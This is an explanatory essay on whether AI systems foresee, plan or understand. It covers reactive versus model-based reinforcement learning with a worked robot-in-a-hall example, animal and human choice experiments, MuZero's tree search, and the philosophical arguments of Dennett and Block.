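# When does an AI system foresee, plan or understand? Criteria, tests and objections

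## What are foresight, planning and understanding, and why is it disputed whether AI has them?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems predict what would follow from each of several options and select the one that scores best. For example, when a driver in Edinburgh enters "London", satellite navigation software works out, say, three routes, estimates a travel time for each from its map and the current traffic, and recommends the fastest. It is natural to say that the software looked ahead and planned a journey, and almost as natural to reply that it did some arithmetic on a map and that any foresight belongs to its engineers. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over such descriptions at least since 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared early AI research to alchemy.

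In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Rovatsos uses almost the same journey to explain how such software can find a route. The program starts at Edinburgh and looks up the neighbouring places in its database, which are Aberdeen, Glasgow and Newcastle. It checks whether any of them is London. None is, so it picks one, looks up that place's neighbours, and carries on until it reaches London. The chain of places that led there is the route. So the program represents places the car has not yet reached, and it examines courses of action before the car has moved.

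The planner lacks any information that nobody put in. In the basic version, the car never runs out of fuel or ends up somewhere unexpected. A designer can fill particular gaps, for instance by adding a 5% chance of breakdown, but can't list every condition that a drive depends on (the qualification problem) or every side effect of making it (the ramification problem). Rovatsos concludes that a planner of this kind is "no less and no more provident than the human" who supplied its theory of the world. The software also has no information about why the driver is going. If she is on her way to a wedding that has moved to Leeds, it will still plan the fastest route to London.

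### Five words that come apart

Whether the navigation system foresees, plans or understands depends partly on what the words mean, and the research literature does little to clarify this. Bubic, von Cramon and Schubotz (2010), in *Prediction, Cognition and the Brain*, complained that researchers use "prediction", "anticipation", "expectation" and "prospection" interchangeably. *The origins of time*, a 2025 review of brain studies in infants, makes the same complaint.

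Prediction is an estimate of what comes next or of what will happen, while anticipation is acting now because of an expected later state. A walker who packs a coat because a weather model predicts rain is anticipating the rain. Bubic and colleagues report a similar contrast from earlier work, though they prefer to use "prediction" as the umbrella term for everything directed at the future. The boundary between the two is unclear. A driver who brakes out of habit before a familiar bend is acting on something to come, perhaps without representing it. Bubic and colleagues leave open whether such implicit anticipation differs from explicit anticipation in kind or only in degree.

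Foresight requires more than a forecast. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, which is about governments, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that we know some systems well enough to predict one likely outcome. With issues like climate change or geopolitical shifts, a range of distinct outcomes is possible, and some will be surprises. She also counts discussing which future people should want as part of foresight. Without that part, foresight means representing several possible futures, including ones unlike the past, and using them to make decisions.

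Planning is choosing steps, before taking them, for their expected contribution to a goal. *Episodic Future Thinking* (Schacter, Benoit and Szpunar, 2017) describes a taxonomy that separates planning from simulation, prediction and intention. Simulation is imagining a specific future, prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, intention is setting a goal, and planning is organising the steps towards it. Many people imagine an event vividly without planning for it. *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* illustrates all four with a meeting: imagining what could happen there, judging whether it will go well, considering what the team wants from it, and preparing for it step by step.

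Engineers have begun to make a similar distinction. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) divides the work of robots and computer-using programs into five functions. These include "Anticipate", which estimates what a candidate action would change (prediction, as defined above), and "Plan", which selects and organises the actions. Only 5 of the 64 benchmarks examined in the paper explicitly assess "Anticipate". The others do not measure the quality of these estimates separately from the overall success rate.

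To understand a situation or subject is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, well enough to handle cases where something has changed. Someone who understands an engine, for example, can work out what would happen if a part were missing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find considerable agreement among philosophers that understanding involves seeing connections and takes more than accumulating facts.

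A system, or a person, can have one of these abilities without the others. A weather model predicts but does not plan. A seismologist can understand why a fault slips without being able to predict the date of the next earthquake. A town council that weighs several flood scenarios and decides not to build on a meadow has used foresight but has not planned, because it has no sequence of steps to organise. A warehouse robot can carry out an engineer's excellent packing sequence without having planned it or understanding why the heavy boxes go at the bottom. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give an example of prediction with no understanding at all. Their noughts and crosses program predicts the next board perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to credit the program with a model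 of the game.

### Five systems

The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The label covers software that calculates protein shapes, plays chess, translates text and recommends films, and she regards grouping them together as part of the marketing. Even for readers who don't share her view of the industry, "Does AI plan?" has no single answer. It has to be asked about particular systems, and five of them span most of the range.

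A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when the reading falls below a set point. A system's policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action, and the thermostat's policy is simple enough to write on one line. The thermostat is a reactive system because its policy maps inputs to actions without evaluating predicted consequences at the time of acting. An engineer designed it to keep the room warm, but the device doesn't compute that outcome when it switches the heating on.

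A chess program with search generates its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. Programmers supplied the rules of chess, so the program can work out exactly what the board will be after each move, even where its scoring of that board is rough.

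A game-playing neural network is a large web of simple units whose connection strengths have been adjusted by training. It can take in a position and put out a move in one pass, without following a strategy that a person wrote down. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from 30 million positions in games between human experts and then, as Rovatsos recounts, from millions of games against itself. AlphaGo also searched ahead when it played, so writers need to specify whether a claim about AlphaGo concerns the networks alone or the whole program.

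A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, a model given "The best pet is a" assigns probabilities to "dog", "cat" and every other token in its vocabulary. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in writing before it answers.

A language model becomes an agent when it can act repeatedly using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Chen and colleagues describe each step with the formula aₖ ~ π(· | g, hₖ, mₖ). At step k, the policy π produces an action a, given the goal g, the interaction history h and the stored memory m. The agent looks something up or changes something, the result goes into the history or the memory, and the cycle repeats. An agent booking a train can thus find that the cheap fare is gone and try another date.

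### What researchers look for inside a network

Anyone who can read code can see what rule the thermostat follows, but nobody wrote the rule a neural network follows, so researchers have to look for it in a large set of numbers.

Researchers often look for a world model, an internal structure from which a system can derive how its surroundings would change, including in response to its own actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a probability distribution, p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). Given the present state s and an action a, the model yields probabilities for the next state, the next observation o and the reward r. A road map does this in a limited way, since one can use it to derive "in York" from "in Newcastle" and "take the road south to York".

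Li and colleagues set a less demanding standard. They imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. If a simple function can read the robot's position on the floor plan from the network's internal activity, and this encoded position determines the motor commands, they say the network uses a world model. It need not be able to simulate a move it has not made. Li and colleagues report watching heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, which is not surprising when the two standards differ this much.

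A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for a recognisable property or concept. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. This showed only a correlation between the feature and the bridge, so the researchers also carried out an intervention, which means they changed the internal activity on purpose to see whether the output changed. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature helps to cause what the model writes.

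A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information out of a network's internal activity. Probes take little compute, but they are easy to over-interpret because a network may contain information that it never uses. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future outputs, yet the task requires no planning. They therefore require causal evidence for latent planning, which is planning that a network does internally without writing it out in its text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information about future words that a probe can detect from the places in a network where changing the activity changes its later text.

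### The objection

Official definitions describe AI in forward-looking terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote in 2019 that AI systems use models of their environment to "formulate options for outcomes" (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). Philosophers tend to be more cautious. Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as an object of knowledge and as a tool for gaining knowledge, but leaves open whether AI could come to know things itself.

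Others think it is a mistake to say that AI systems foresee or plan. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the kind of system they have in mind. Software makes a prediction, mostly from statistical regularities in historical data, and then a threshold, a business rule or an optimiser converts the prediction into an action. For example, a bank's program might block any payment with a fraud score above 0.9. These critics argue that the forecast is just a number computed from earlier inputs, and that acting on it is just a reaction. Even with more steps, more options and better scores, they argue, the system would still be reacting to data and selecting an action, without anticipating or comprehending a situation.

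Nadin (2017) makes the sharpest version of the objection in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*. He contrasts "the reactive nature of the artificial" with "the anticipatory nature of the living" and argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is only very effective data processing. He harshly criticizes a US intelligence research agency for using "anticipatory intelligence" to mean timely and accurate forecasts. In an interview with the computing magazine Ubiquity, he traced the Latin *anticipare* to a root that he translates as "to understand before". By that definition, even an accurate forecast is not enough to count as anticipation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a milder objection. It says that people predict reactively, as when they dodge an oncoming truck in a split second, but also predict spontaneously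 and keep revising the possible outcomes. It denies that current AI can predict in this second way. Its example is a model that classifies objects in images, which is very different from an agent that rebooks a train.

At least four different complaints travel under this one objection, and they call for different evidence.

Someone who denies that AI systems foresee, plan or understand may mean that these systems have no world model. Zidan and colleagues argue that language models such as GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024) lack a persistent representation of the state of the world, reason poorly about causes and struggle with long plans. This objection does not apply to the chess program, whose programmers gave it the rules of its world.

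Or it may mean that the system does not grasp the situation, whatever information it has stored. The philosopher Przegalińska, in *AI is a marketing trick*, calls today's models powerful pattern-matchers and denies that they think. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument from sceptics in business strategy. They say that judging where a market is heading may take a tacit reading of weak signals by someone who understands the unfolding context, and that AI may misread those signals. The extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz reject the view that language models are a practical approximation to Blockhead.

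Another view is that AI systems lack a stake in the outcome. An animal that misjudges the winter may starve, whereas a navigation system that misjudges the traffic loses nothing, and its goal came from the driver. Living things take in energy to keep themselves going, and some authors hold that only a being that has to maintain its own existence can anticipate in the full sense. Better forecasts or a richer world model would not answer this objection. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, as Nadin recounts, held a related view, associating decisions with computation and reserving choice for human beings.

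Finally, some object that AI has only past data to go on. The political scientist Öhman argues in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past* that data are traces of earlier events, so whatever comes from data comes from the past. The sceptics in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* add that AI can recombine old patterns but cannot originate the causal theories that change which patterns matter, and will therefore miss turning points. Rovatsos agrees that machine learning is based on the assumption that the future is an extrapolation of the past, but he points out that human stock market experts have also often met a future that none of their models predicted.

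A chess program has an exact model of the rules of chess but nothing at stake in the game, while an earthworm has its life at stake but presumably doesn't have much of a model of its world.

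## What separates reacting from choosing among predicted outcomes?

Some critics call AI systems reactive, a word with a fairly exact meaning in computer science. A reactive system, like the thermostat, doesn't evaluate predicted consequences when it acts. Some AI researchers have championed such systems, and Rovatsos mentions their claim that a machine can be intelligent without an explicit predictive model of the world. Whether a system is reactive depends on how it chooses its actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has two main methods for choosing actions, and both are simple enough to work through by hand.

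Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a passage with food at the end, and the right door leads to a passage with water at the end. The robot's designer has set the reward at 10 for reaching the food and 4 for reaching the water. Later rewards count for less, so the robot multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, of 0.9 for each step of delay. Opening a door is one step and walking down the passage is the next. Opening the left door is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and opening the right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot should go left.

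### Stored values and computed values

A model-free system learns these two numbers from experience and stores them. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each situation s. All entries start at zero, and after every action the system corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that immediately followed the action, and s′ is the situation the action led to. V(s′) is the highest value stored for any action in s′, or zero if the trip has ended. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome was better than the stored value implied. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the system corrects in each update. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses a closely related rule to model human choices.

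Let α be 0.5. On the robot's first trip, opening the left door brings no reward and leads to a passage whose value is still zero, so the door's value stays at zero. Reaching the food then raises the value of walking down the passage from 0 to 5. On the second trip the door leads to something worth 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the door's value rises to 2.25. It reaches 4.5 on the third trip and eventually settles close to 9. The value has spread backwards from the food to the door, but the table stores only a number for opening the door and doesn't record that the door leads to food.

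A model-based system doesn't store the value of a door. It stores the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the reward R(s′) for arriving there. When it has to choose, it computes the values:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Σ means the sum over every situation s′ that might follow, and max means taking the best action a′ available there. Because Q appears on both sides, the system has to work out the next action's value to get this one's, and so on until the trip ends. Opening the left door leads to the left passage with probability 1 and brings a reward of 0. Walking on from there brings 10, so the value of opening the left door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

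As long as nothing changes, the two robots behave identically, but the model-based one does more computation at every choice. It has an advantage in learning, because a model of the world is often easier to learn than a full policy, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) points out.

### Spoiling the food and swapping the passages

Now the food spoils. Someone carries the robot straight to the food, where it receives a reward of 0 instead of 10, and then carries it back to the hall. The model-based robot has changed R for the food, so it computes 0 for the left door and 3.6 for the right door, and it goes right at once. The model-free robot has not opened a door since the food spoiled, so its table still contains 9 and 3.6, and it goes left. With α at 0.5, it will go left four times before the value of the left door drops below 3.6.

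This test is called outcome revaluation. An experimenter changes the value of an outcome, then checks whether choices change before any new practice. The check has to come first because enough practice would update the stored values, and the two robots would behave alike again.

An experimenter can also change where actions lead. Starting with the robots as they were before the food spoiled, the experimenter rebuilds the passages so that the left one ends at the water and the right one at the food. The experimenter then places each robot inside each passage and lets it walk to the end, but doesn't let it open a door. The model-based robot combines what it learned in the passages with what it had already stored about the doors. It computes 3.6 for left and 9 for right, and goes right. The model-free robot corrects its values for walking down the passages but not for opening the doors, so it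 goes left and ends up at the water.

There is a method in between, called the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in the 1990s. Instead of storing values, it stores how often the system expects to arrive in each later situation after taking an action, with later arrivals discounted:

M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(s′, t) ]

E stands for the expected value. The count t starts at 0 for the arrival caused by the action itself, and I(s′, t) is 1 if the robot arrives in s′ at that point and 0 otherwise. The system calculates the value of an action by multiplying each expected arrival by its reward and adding the results: Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′). For the left door, M is 0.9 for the food and 0 for the water, so its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 9.

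When the food spoils, its value drops from 10 to 0, so the left door is worth 0 and the robot correctly goes right without looking ahead step by step. When someone swaps the passages, the robot wrongly goes left, because its entry for the left door still contains 0.9 for the food. The robot updates its expectations for each passage as it walks there, but it updates its expectations for a door only on trips that begin with opening that door.

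| Method | Original maze | Food spoiled | Fresh food, passages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values (model-free) | left 9, right 3.6: goes left | left 9, right 3.6: goes left | left 9, right 3.6: goes left |
| Successor representation | left 9, right 3.6: goes left | left 0, right 3.6: goes right | left 9, right 3.6: goes left |
| Look-ahead (model-based) | left 9, right 3.6: goes left | left 0, right 3.6: goes right | left 3.6, right 9: goes right |

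*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in simulated mazes. After exploring a maze at random and then learning where a reward was, a system with a successor representation immediately had the shortest path to it. After learning that a barrier blocked its usual path, the system still headed for the barrier instead of taking a detour. No parameter settings made a failing method pass. Russek and colleagues also built versions that recompute the representation before each choice or revise it between choices by replaying old experiences, which partly solved the problem.

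A robot that uses the successor representation is hard to classify as either reactive or planning. It evaluates predicted consequences when it acts, so it isn't purely reactive, but it made those predictions earlier and doesn't put together a sequence of steps.

### Rats, levers and Tibetan characters

Psychologists originally devised these tests for animals. In the early twentieth century Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which says that an animal tends to repeat actions that were followed by reward. The model-free update is a mathematical version of this law. Experiments with rats challenged it. Blodgett in 1929, and later Edward Tolman, let rats explore mazes that contained no food. As Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, the rats' performance improved abruptly once food appeared,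 so they must have learned the layout without reward. Tolman called this latent learning and argued in 1948 that the animals had formed a cognitive map.

Simulations by Russek and colleagues show that a successor representation is enough for latent learning, so the animal doesn't need to search a map. Taking the right detour is better evidence that an animal searches a map, and Russek and colleagues cite some early studies in which animals did this.

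Xiong and colleagues claim to have found latent learning in language models too. They first trained the models on their own answers without checking whether the answers were right, and only later introduced rewards. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from an average of 9.4 to 22.3 on six sets of mathematics problems before receiving any reward, and ended at 41.3, against 40.6 for the same model trained with rewards throughout. The resemblance to Tolman's rats is loose. The rats showed what they had learned when food appeared, whereas the models' scores had already risen before any reward. The experimenters also didn't change the value of an outcome and then test whether the models' choices changed before further training.

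Outcome devaluation, the usual test in rats, corresponds to spoiling the robot's food. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard design. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, they count presses on each lever without delivering any pellets, so that the animal can't learn during the test that one lever now yields food it dislikes. The second lever matters because an animal that merely felt unwell would press both less.

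After moderate training, animals avoid the lever for the devalued pellets. After extensive training under suitable conditions, they press it regardless, which psychologists call a habit. Russek and colleagues summarise studies in which damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stopped rodents from adjusting after devaluation, while damage to a neighbouring part left them able to adjust even after extensive training. Because the same rat can press the same lever either out of habit or for the outcome it predicts, it makes little sense to ask whether rats in general are reactive.

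Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, whereas the two-step task, designed for people, gives one on almost every trial. The robot's hall becomes a two-step task if each door opens onto its usual passage only 70% of the time. Suppose the robot opens the right door, ends up in the left passage by chance, and finds food. A model-free robot raises the value of the right door because it opened that door. A model-based robot raises its estimate of the left passage's value, so next time it opens the left door, which usually leads there.

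In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people about 200 trials of a two-stage choice task. In each trial, people first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Each option usually led to its own coloured screen (a common transition) but sometimes led to the other option's screen (a rare transition). There they chose again for a chance of winning money. The chances changed slowly, so people had to keep learning. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the reward had followed a common or a rare transition, as the model-based account predicts. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two accounts to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed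 that activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had taken for a purely model-free signal, reflected both.

Later experiments looked for successor representations in people. In a typical design, described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later parts again, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and finally say which opening picture they prefer. People adjust to both changes, but do better when the rewards are swapped, which suggests that they combine stored expectations with some look-ahead or replay. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) examines how people acquire such expectations, which was still unknown at the time.

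### Passing without looking ahead

A system can behave like the model-based robot without computing anything like the look-ahead formula. Akam and colleagues showed this for the two-step task with simulated agents. One agent learned a habit for each possible result of the previous trial, such as "after a reward on the blue screen, choose the first character". It produced the pattern that researchers take as the mark of planning, although it had no representation of which choice usually leads to which screen. They also found that planning gives little or no advantage over model-free learning in the original task. Their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

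Experimenters can make such habits useless. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally switch, so no fixed link between the last rewarded screen and the next choice keeps working. This helps rule out simple habits, but a network with memory isn't limited to those.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a model-free method to train a network with memory on many rounds of a modified two-step task. The more rewarding screen varied from round to round. The trained network adapted within a round, using its memory of recent choices and rewards, and its choices showed the model-based pattern. The paper acknowledges that other interpretations are possible. Because the transition probabilities were the same in every round, a rule like the one in Akam's simulation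 would have been enough to produce this pattern.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined a network's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to find rewards in mazes. For each new maze, the network received a record of an exploratory walk and had to choose moves from a given place. In open grids, it did almost as well as possible after a single encounter with the reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. Judged by its behaviour, the network appears to plan.

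Fang and Rajan found no sign that the network searched along the path. It still chose correctly when they blocked its access to memories of the places between its position and the goal. In the grids, it seemed to compute its position and the angle to the goal, then move in that direction. In branching mazes, it appeared to mark the memories on the route to the reward as it read them, then check whether its current place was marked. Fang and Rajan also did not find the stored values of a standard model-free learner, and they conclude that the network is neither model-based nor model-free.

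A network could pass both of the robot's tests in a similar way. If its training included thousands of halls in which food sometimes spoiled and passages sometimes changed ends, it could learn to open the right door whenever it had just found water at the end of the left passage. It would then be following a rule that maps history to action, without evaluating consequences when it chooses. Failure is more informative, because a robot that has registered the spoiled food and still goes left can't be computing the left door's value from the food's current value.

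This affects what tests of language models can show. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave an early language model a written version of the two-step task and concluded that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the same task for Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that any system performing the task must have a mechanism that uses the transition structure to evaluate opening choices. Akam's habit-learning agent is a counterexample, at least if performing the task means producing the familiar pattern of choices. Some trained networks may well search internally, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

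### Programs that search

Anyone with the code for navigation software or a chess program can see that it compares predicted outcomes, so there is less to infer. These programs use tree search, which applies look-ahead to problems that are too big to work through completely. The present situation is the root of the tree and each possible action is a branch, with further branches for what could follow. The tree for the robot's hall has two branches, each extending one step past the door. Go has far too many branches to examine them all, so a program also has to decide which ones are worth following.

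MuZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, did this without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far, such as images of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates how promising each action is and how much total reward will follow.

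Before each move MuZero ran many simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each one started at the root and moved down the tree, picking the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · p(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, and p(s, a) is the network's initial preference for it. N(s, a) is how often the search has already tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that situation. The weight c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. An action therefore gets attention if it has done well so far, or if it looks promising and the search has neglected it. On leaving the known part of the tree, MuZero added one new situation, estimated its value v, and passed the result back up the line:

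G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Here r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards along a sequence of n actions. In the robot's hall, opening the left door and walking to the food would pass back a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, where v is zero because the trip is over. MuZero then chose its real move according to how often the search had tried each action.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that, unlike MuZero, was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best previous model-free system in 42 of 57 Atari games. When the researchers replaced its training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the system learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

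At the end of training, MuZero played the Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the network's first preference. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. The same trained network is therefore reactive only when it runs without search, even if it would make the same move with search.

Searching would not guarantee that MuZero passed the robot's tests either. DeepMind trained MuZero's hidden states only to help predict rewards, values and moves, so they need not contain anything that corresponds to food. If MuZero learned beside the food that it had spoiled, its model might still predict the old reward at the end of the left passage. MuZero would then compare predicted outcomes and still go left.

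### What is left of "merely reactive"

Some AI systems do only react. The bank program that blocks payments with high fraud scores is as reactive as a thermostat, because it doesn't estimate what would follow from blocking a payment or letting it through. If it estimated the cost of turning away an honest customer and the cost of paying a thief, and chose the option with the lower cost, it would no longer be purely reactive. The navigation software, the chess program and MuZero with its search running aren't purely reactive either, because they choose among predicted outcomes.

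A critic like Nadin could call all of this reaction, since the program's inputs and stored numbers determine what it does. But by that standard, a rat that stops pressing the lever that delivers poisoned pellets is also reacting, if its brain obeys physical laws, and the word no longer separates the living from the artificial. The critic also can't say that the model-based robot lacks a world model, because P and R together are a very small one. The critic has to object instead that such a system doesn't grasp its situation, has nothing at stake in it, or has only past data to go on. All three objections can be raised against the robot even when it correctly avoids the spoiled food, since it would make the same choice if the 10 stood for something other than food.

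## What makes it true that a system plans?

If planning means choosing steps in advance because they should help achieve a goal, the look-ahead robot in the hall plans. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some think it is the pattern in the robot's behaviour, and regard the calculation inside as just one way to produce that pattern. Others think it is the calculation itself. Still others think it depends on whether the robot could learn from a bad choice, or whether it would stick to a good one. So a critic and a defender of AI can agree on every fact about a chess program and still disagree about whether it plans.

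### Goals that help to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

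The intentional stance is often the only practical one to take towards a chess computer. Its opponent can't run the code in her head, but she can expect it not to take her knight if it would later lose a rook as a result. Dennett writes that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. Assuming that the computer is rational therefore rules out most moves, even when it doesn't identify a single one that the computer will make.

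Dennett claims that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. He is not writing about planning in particular, but his standard extends to it easily. By that standard, a system plans if we can predict its behaviour better by crediting it with a goal and steps chosen to reach it than by using rival methods.

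One worry is that every object would count as having beliefs and desires. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict that it would stay put without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who knew so much physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so perhaps people have beliefs only relative to observers who know less physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In his view, people are free to adopt the intentional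 stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

The thermostat is a long-standing difficulty for this view, because one can predict it by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder and therefore switches on the boiler. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs but removes most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The look-ahead robot's 10 has the same problem.

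Dennett answers by imagining the thermostat with more connections to the world. It gets an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, until in practice its internal states can only be about heating that room. Dennett finds very large differences of degree between the thermostat and a human being, but "no magic moment".

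The intentional stance works better for belief than for planning. It may make an ordinary thermostat a believer of the weakest kind, but it doesn't make it a planner. To predict the fuel-buying heater, an observer might have to mention steps and their purposes, such as comparing dealers to get cheap oil. The thermostat takes no such steps. "It switches on below 20 degrees" predicts everything it does, so describing it in terms of goals doesn't improve the prediction.

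### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that behaviour alone can't be enough. His counterexample, Blockhead, has to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is human.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. A vast team of programmers lists them all and keeps the ones in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

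Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing needn't resemble ours, because Martians might think very differently from us and still be intelligent.

Another example in Block's paper is closer to planning. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black on one board and White on the other. He copies the opening move of the grandmaster playing White onto the other board, copies the other grandmaster's reply back, and so on. Jones is only passing on the grandmasters' plans, though an onlooker would credit him with brilliant plans of his own.

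Blockhead's table would be absurdly large. Block arbitrarily supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. The table needs a reply for every sequence of sentences that the judge could have typed so far. That makes 10¹⁵ replies after one sentence, 10³⁰ after two and 10⁷⁵ after five. The sixth sentence would require 10⁹⁰ replies, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge to type up to 85 words at a time and estimates that a single turn has more than 10³⁶⁷ possibilities.

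In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile the philosophers' view that passing the test can't prove intelligence with the strong sense that a machine that passed would have to be intelligent. He accepts statistical proof instead of logical proof, given weak assumptions about what can physically exist. In a later blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports a calculation, based on the capacity of space and time to store and transmit information, that a machine relying on memorised answers could not pass a test longer than a few seconds.

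Block anticipated this kind of reply. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A defender could amend the definition so that intelligence means responding sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says Dennett urged this amendment on him at a conference in 1978. He answers that it concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

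McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. If a program could model a human mind, automatic rules could turn it into a table that gives the same replies, so nobody would have to write the table by imagining conversations. Anyone who credits the program with thought would then have to explain why the table has none. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's use of language, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

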